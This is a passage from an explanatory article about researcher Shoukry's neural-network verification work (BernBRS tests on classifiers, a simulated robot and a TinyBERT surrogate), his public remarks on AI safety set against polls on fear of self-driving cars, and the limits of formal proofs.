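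Albool and Shoukry first ran the method 859 times on random networks with two inputs, where they could compute the true set on a fine grid. No grid point contradicted the bounds. They then tested it on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In each test, they took a box of slightly altered versions of one image and tried to determine which half of them the network labelled with the larger margin.

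The comparison method, based on CROWN, took about as long to run. Its inner set was empty in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105. BernBRS did much better, but its results depended heavily on how the network was trained. For the widest classifiers, the average inner ratio was between 0.37 and 0.48 when training kept the activations' slopes within set limits, but between 0.02 and 0.14 when it followed the DeepBern-Nets method, so BernBRS certified very little for those networks. Albool and Shoukry wrote the comparison program themselves because two stronger candidates, INVPROP and PREMAP, work only on ReLU networks.

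The classifiers scored at least 96.6% on MNIST, 88.9% on traffic signs and 48.2% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score is low, but fully connected networks like these generally do badly on that dataset. There are no matching ReLU classifiers for comparison, so the scores do not show how much the Bernstein activations reduce accuracy.

### A running robot and a language model

Two case studies applied BernBRS to more realistic systems. The first was Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 17 state variables and six commands. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein controller for it and ran it 50 times. The robot fell in eight runs. They analysed five of the falls to find which states up to a second earlier would have led to the same outcome.

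BernBRS analysed the controller itself but could not analyse the simulator. Albool and Shoukry therefore replaced MuJoCo with a linear approximation around each recorded path and combined it with the controller in a single network of up to 40 layers. The certificates apply to that surrogate network and guarantee nothing about the robot in MuJoCo, whose motion can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. In four of the five falls, the approximate path stayed within 0.04 times the half-width of the smaller box of starting states from the recorded path. In the fifth it strayed by up to 1.6 half-widths, so a certificate there is much weaker evidence about the original fall. Albool and Shoukry also took states that BernBRS had certified as leading to a fall and replayed them in MuJoCo, but this tests only samples and cannot extend the proof to the simulator.

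The second case study was TinyBERT, a small language model that they had trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced its last block and classifier with a Bernstein network trained to imitate them. This surrogate gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. In 43 sentences that both models had labelled correctly, they let the numerical representation of one word vary within a box around its original value and used BernBRS to determine which variations would keep the label.

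The boxes contained 6,321 actual words, counting repeats. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the surrogate's label unchanged and left one undecided. Albool and Shoukry then put each word into its sentence and ran TinyBERT itself, which kept the label every time. They present this as a test of those words, not a guarantee for TinyBERT. The test was also fairly easy, since none of the words changed TinyBERT's label and the experiment therefore could not show whether the surrogate would have revealed one that did.

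## Public views on AI safety

Shoukry's public remarks on AI safety are brief. Most appeared in university notices about his awards, on research posters and in a talk abstract, and nearly all concern physical machines such as cars and drones.

### Statements from 2019 to 2022

When the University of Maryland announced his NSF grant on 12 February 2019, Shoukry said that the safety of AI-controlled cyber-physical systems was "still an under-studied problem". He added that it was therefore no surprise that such systems had failed and killed people. His long-term aim was to develop formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking hardware and software) that could establish whether these machines are safe. The Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab page from his Maryland years repeats the remark about deaths.

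His fullest statement came on 3 August 2021, in UC Irvine's article about his IEEE award. He said that neural networks are "highly complex" and that people typically treat them as black boxes whose behaviour is hard to interpret. He also said that public rejection "increases significantly with every failure", and that more than 75% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 64% were afraid to share the road with one. Unless someone dealt with these concerns in advance, he said, they would become a serious barrier to "adopting these technologies permanently". The article's writer, paraphrasing him, also warns of "catastrophic consequences" if a neural network makes a wrong decision in a car, drone or smart city.

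An undated one-slide summary of the NSF grant, posted on CPS-VO, also mentions the polls and adds that unnamed companies had gone out of business citing concerns about the safety and reliability of AI. In the abstract for his 2022 KAUST talk, Shoukry still called safety "an understudied problem" and listed robustness and fairness among the properties he wanted to verify.

Together these remarks amount to an argument that engineers should prove a controller is safe before they deploy it. AI-controlled machines have killed people, and the networks are too hard to interpret for anyone to rule out more deaths by inspecting them. Each failure also reduces public trust, and losing enough of it could keep the technology out of use. Shoukry has not set the argument out in these steps. In the same 2021 article, he spoke of addressing the concerns "proactively", and it was his colleague Al Faruque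 who talked about verifying systems "before they're deployed".

### Deaths and opacity

The claim about deaths is true. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, eleven months before Shoukry's first statement (Insurance Journal, 2019). He did not name this or any other accident. A death shows that the system failed, but the cause could be a sensor, ordinary code or a human supervisor rather than the neural network. Verifying the network would prevent only the deaths that it causes.

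Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people are slow to adopt them because they overrate their own driving. If he is right, waiting for a proof could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is a strong objection to a rule that no car may drive until someone has verified all of it, which Shoukry has not called for in any of these statements. It is a much weaker objection to proofs that engineers produce alongside road tests.

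Later sources support his point about opacity. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on research needs, finds that users still cannot see how complex AI models work and that the models' predictions come with no safety guarantees. The organisers of ICLR's 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* list the same lack of transparency as a concern in healthcare, driving and legal decisions.

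The better reason to prefer proofs to tests is that tests cover only the cases someone tries. A network's opacity is a weak reason on its own, since a crash test works well on a car whose design nobody understands. A proof establishes which outputs the network can produce, but it doesn't make the network any easier to interpret.

Proofs are also hard to get. On a poster, Shoukry (2024) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. He addressed this by changing the activation function, as in DeepBern-Nets, and he reports verifying networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. A fast check can still be inconclusive, as BernBRS often was on its widest classifiers.

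Shoukry's word "under-studied" still seems fair for the networks he was talking about, which control machines, but it is less accurate for neural network verification in general. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen verification tools as of January 2025 and an annual competition that began in 2020. Those tools mostly check a network by itself. Cordeiro and colleagues describe programming-language support for verifying systems controlled by networks as "nascent", and the report of an expert meeting in Japan, NII Shonan Meeting (2026), found that large general-purpose models bring significant new difficulties for testing and verification.

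### Fear of self-driving cars

Shoukry did not name his polls, but the figures match two surveys that were already several years old. AAA, the American motoring organisation, found that 78% of people were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, which Fortune (2017) reported as "more than 75%". The other figure matches a January 2018 poll of 1,005 adults by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that wanted stricter federal rules. Ontario Trucking Association's *Poll* gives the result as about 64% "concerned" about sharing the road, a milder word than Shoukry's "afraid".

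Both polls predate the death in Tempe, so they can't show how the public reacted to it. The AAA figure was well out of date by the time Shoukry used it. In 2021 AAA found that only 54% of respondents were afraid, according to Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing company.

AAA's other surveys give a rough test of his claim that every failure increases rejection. Korosec (2018) reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars had fallen to 63% in December 2017 and rose again after the Uber crash. Insurance Journal put it at 73% in 2018 and 71% in 2019. These figures fit his claim, but the share then dropped to 54% in 2021, which would be odd if the effects of failures on public opinion accumulated. It was 55% in 2022 and jumped to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear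 of Self-Driving Cars*. A fatal crash probably raises fear for a while, but these figures don't show that the effect lasts, and one annual number can't separate the effect of crashes from everything else that changes people's minds.

The latest AAA figure is from 2025, when 61% of 888 respondents were afraid, 13% trusted the cars and 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 about comfort instead of fear. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one. That looks close to Shoukry's 75%, but someone can be uncomfortable in a car without being too afraid to get in.

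*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. Only 24.5% would feel comfortable driving alongside an autonomous vehicle, and 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. The rest were not necessarily uncomfortable, because the five-point answer scale presumably had a neutral midpoint.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars over those years, but more comfortable with driverless trains. Their most common worry was malfunction, which is the problem Shoukry works on. More recently, Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reported signs in October that attitudes may be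 softening.

Driverless cars are spreading despite public fear of them. The robotaxi company Waymo was offering rides in 11 American cities by spring 2026, according to Gizmodo. In a Gallup poll published in April 2026, 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018, but only 19% said they would own or lease one, according to UPI's *Gallup*. Fear may be a bigger obstacle for a carmaker that wants to sell driverless cars to everyone than for a robotaxi service, which can grow even if only a minority of people are willing to ride.

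Riding in an autonomous vehicle may also do more for trust than any proof. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride in the first place. Still, few passengers will read a verification certificate, so proofs would have to build trust mainly by preventing crashes or persuading regulators and insurers.

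### What a proof can leave out

Shoukry has acknowledged two limits of verification. In his poster for the NSF grant on CPS-VO, which is undated but cites papers from 2021, he notes that there are no widely accepted, precise mathematical specifications of correct behaviour for AI agents. He also warns that a formally verified system "may still fail in real scenarios" because the model used in the proof differs from the real system.

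Specifications are easiest to write when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, a neural network that takes five measurements of a nearby aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. The engineers behind the collision-avoidance software wrote nine rules for it. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

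Nobody can write a similar rule for "brake when there is a pedestrian" if the input is a camera image, because there is no exact definition of which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. Researchers often verify robustness instead, a property like the one Khedr and Shoukry proved for their image classifiers:

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε

Here x̂ is an original input, such as a photograph, x is any slightly altered version of it, f is the network, and ε and δ are small numbers. The formula requires the output to stay nearly the same but doesn't require it to be correct, so a network that misses the pedestrian in the original photograph and in every altered copy also satisfies it.

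The braking car on ice and the running robot both show the gap between model and reality. For such cases, Shoukry's poster proposes "blame analysis", or working out what went wrong when a verified system fails. It also aims to identify the environments in which an AI-controlled system is unsafe to operate, a goal repeated in the 2024 poster. This is sensible because a proof is much more useful to an operator who knows where it stops applying, but the approach can't help with conditions that nobody thought to model.

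Cordeiro and colleagues argue more broadly that even a correct proof may concern the wrong object. Verifiers usually check a version of the network converted to a standard file format, and they may calculate with exact real numbers where the training software used rounded ones. The standard language for writing specifications, VNN-LIB, has no formal definition of what its statements mean. It can refer to only one network at a time, and the one-line robustness formula above takes a couple of thousand lines to write out for a set of images.

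They also describe an "embedding gap". A car's specification is about distances and speeds, but its neural network receives and returns lists of numbers. Other code converts sensor readings into the network's input and the network's output into a command. A proof about the network therefore guarantees something about the car only if that code is also correct.

The best reply is in the same paper, which describes two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle. Both let engineers write short specifications, connect them directly to a dataset and translate them for existing verifiers. Vehicle can also pass a proved property of a network to Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that engineers can use the property in a proof about the larger system. However, Vehicle works with far fewer verification tools than CAISAR.

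This answers the complaint about language well and helps engineers bridge the embedding gap, but it leaves Shoukry's two limits mostly in place. A better language still can't define a pedestrian, and a proof in Agda is only as reliable as its assumptions about the brakes and the road.

### Wider work since 2025

Shoukry has since joined two projects that extend beyond technical research. One is UC Irvine's Engineering+ Society Institute, where he is on the core team. The engineering school announced on 4 June 2025 that the institute would focus on AI. According to UC Irvine's *Samueli School's Engineering+ Society Institute to Focus on AI* (2025), it has about $2.5 million over five years. This is a modest budget, roughly $500,000 a year for a core team of nine. The institute plans to do technical research on trustworthy AI, work with social scientists, lawyers and artists, and make policy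 recommendations.

In the announcement, the institute's director, Athina Markopoulou, mentions public concern about "longer-term existential threats" and projections that superintelligence could arrive within three to six years. The announcement does not quote Shoukry. Searches found no public statement by him on catastrophic risk, regulation or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems).

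In April 2026, the Samueli Foundation funded "Engineering Trust: Toward a UCI-UCLA Roadmap for Transformative Trustworthy AI", a two-part workshop that Shoukry will lead with Yanning Shen, also at Irvine, and Quanquan Gu, a computer scientist at UCLA. UC Irvine's *Samueli Foundation Selects 6 UCI-UCLA Engineering Collaborative Grants* (2026) describes a gap between AI's strong performance in controlled settings and its "profound unreliability" in uses such as healthcare, autonomous systems and finance. It says that hallucinations, plausible but false outputs, erode trust and so hold back the benefits of AI. This closely resembles Shoukry's 2021 argument about cars, but the wording is the school's. The announcement gives no dates for the workshops.

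Hallucination makes the specification problem harder because there is no formula for whether an arbitrary sentence is true, as there is for a braking distance. Researchers who apply formal methods to language models have therefore started with narrower properties. In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, the abstract for a May 2026 talk, Singh (2026) acknowledges that people often dismiss formal verification as too rigid or unscalable for such models. He reports methods that certify properties such as whether a model writes secure code, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks can give.
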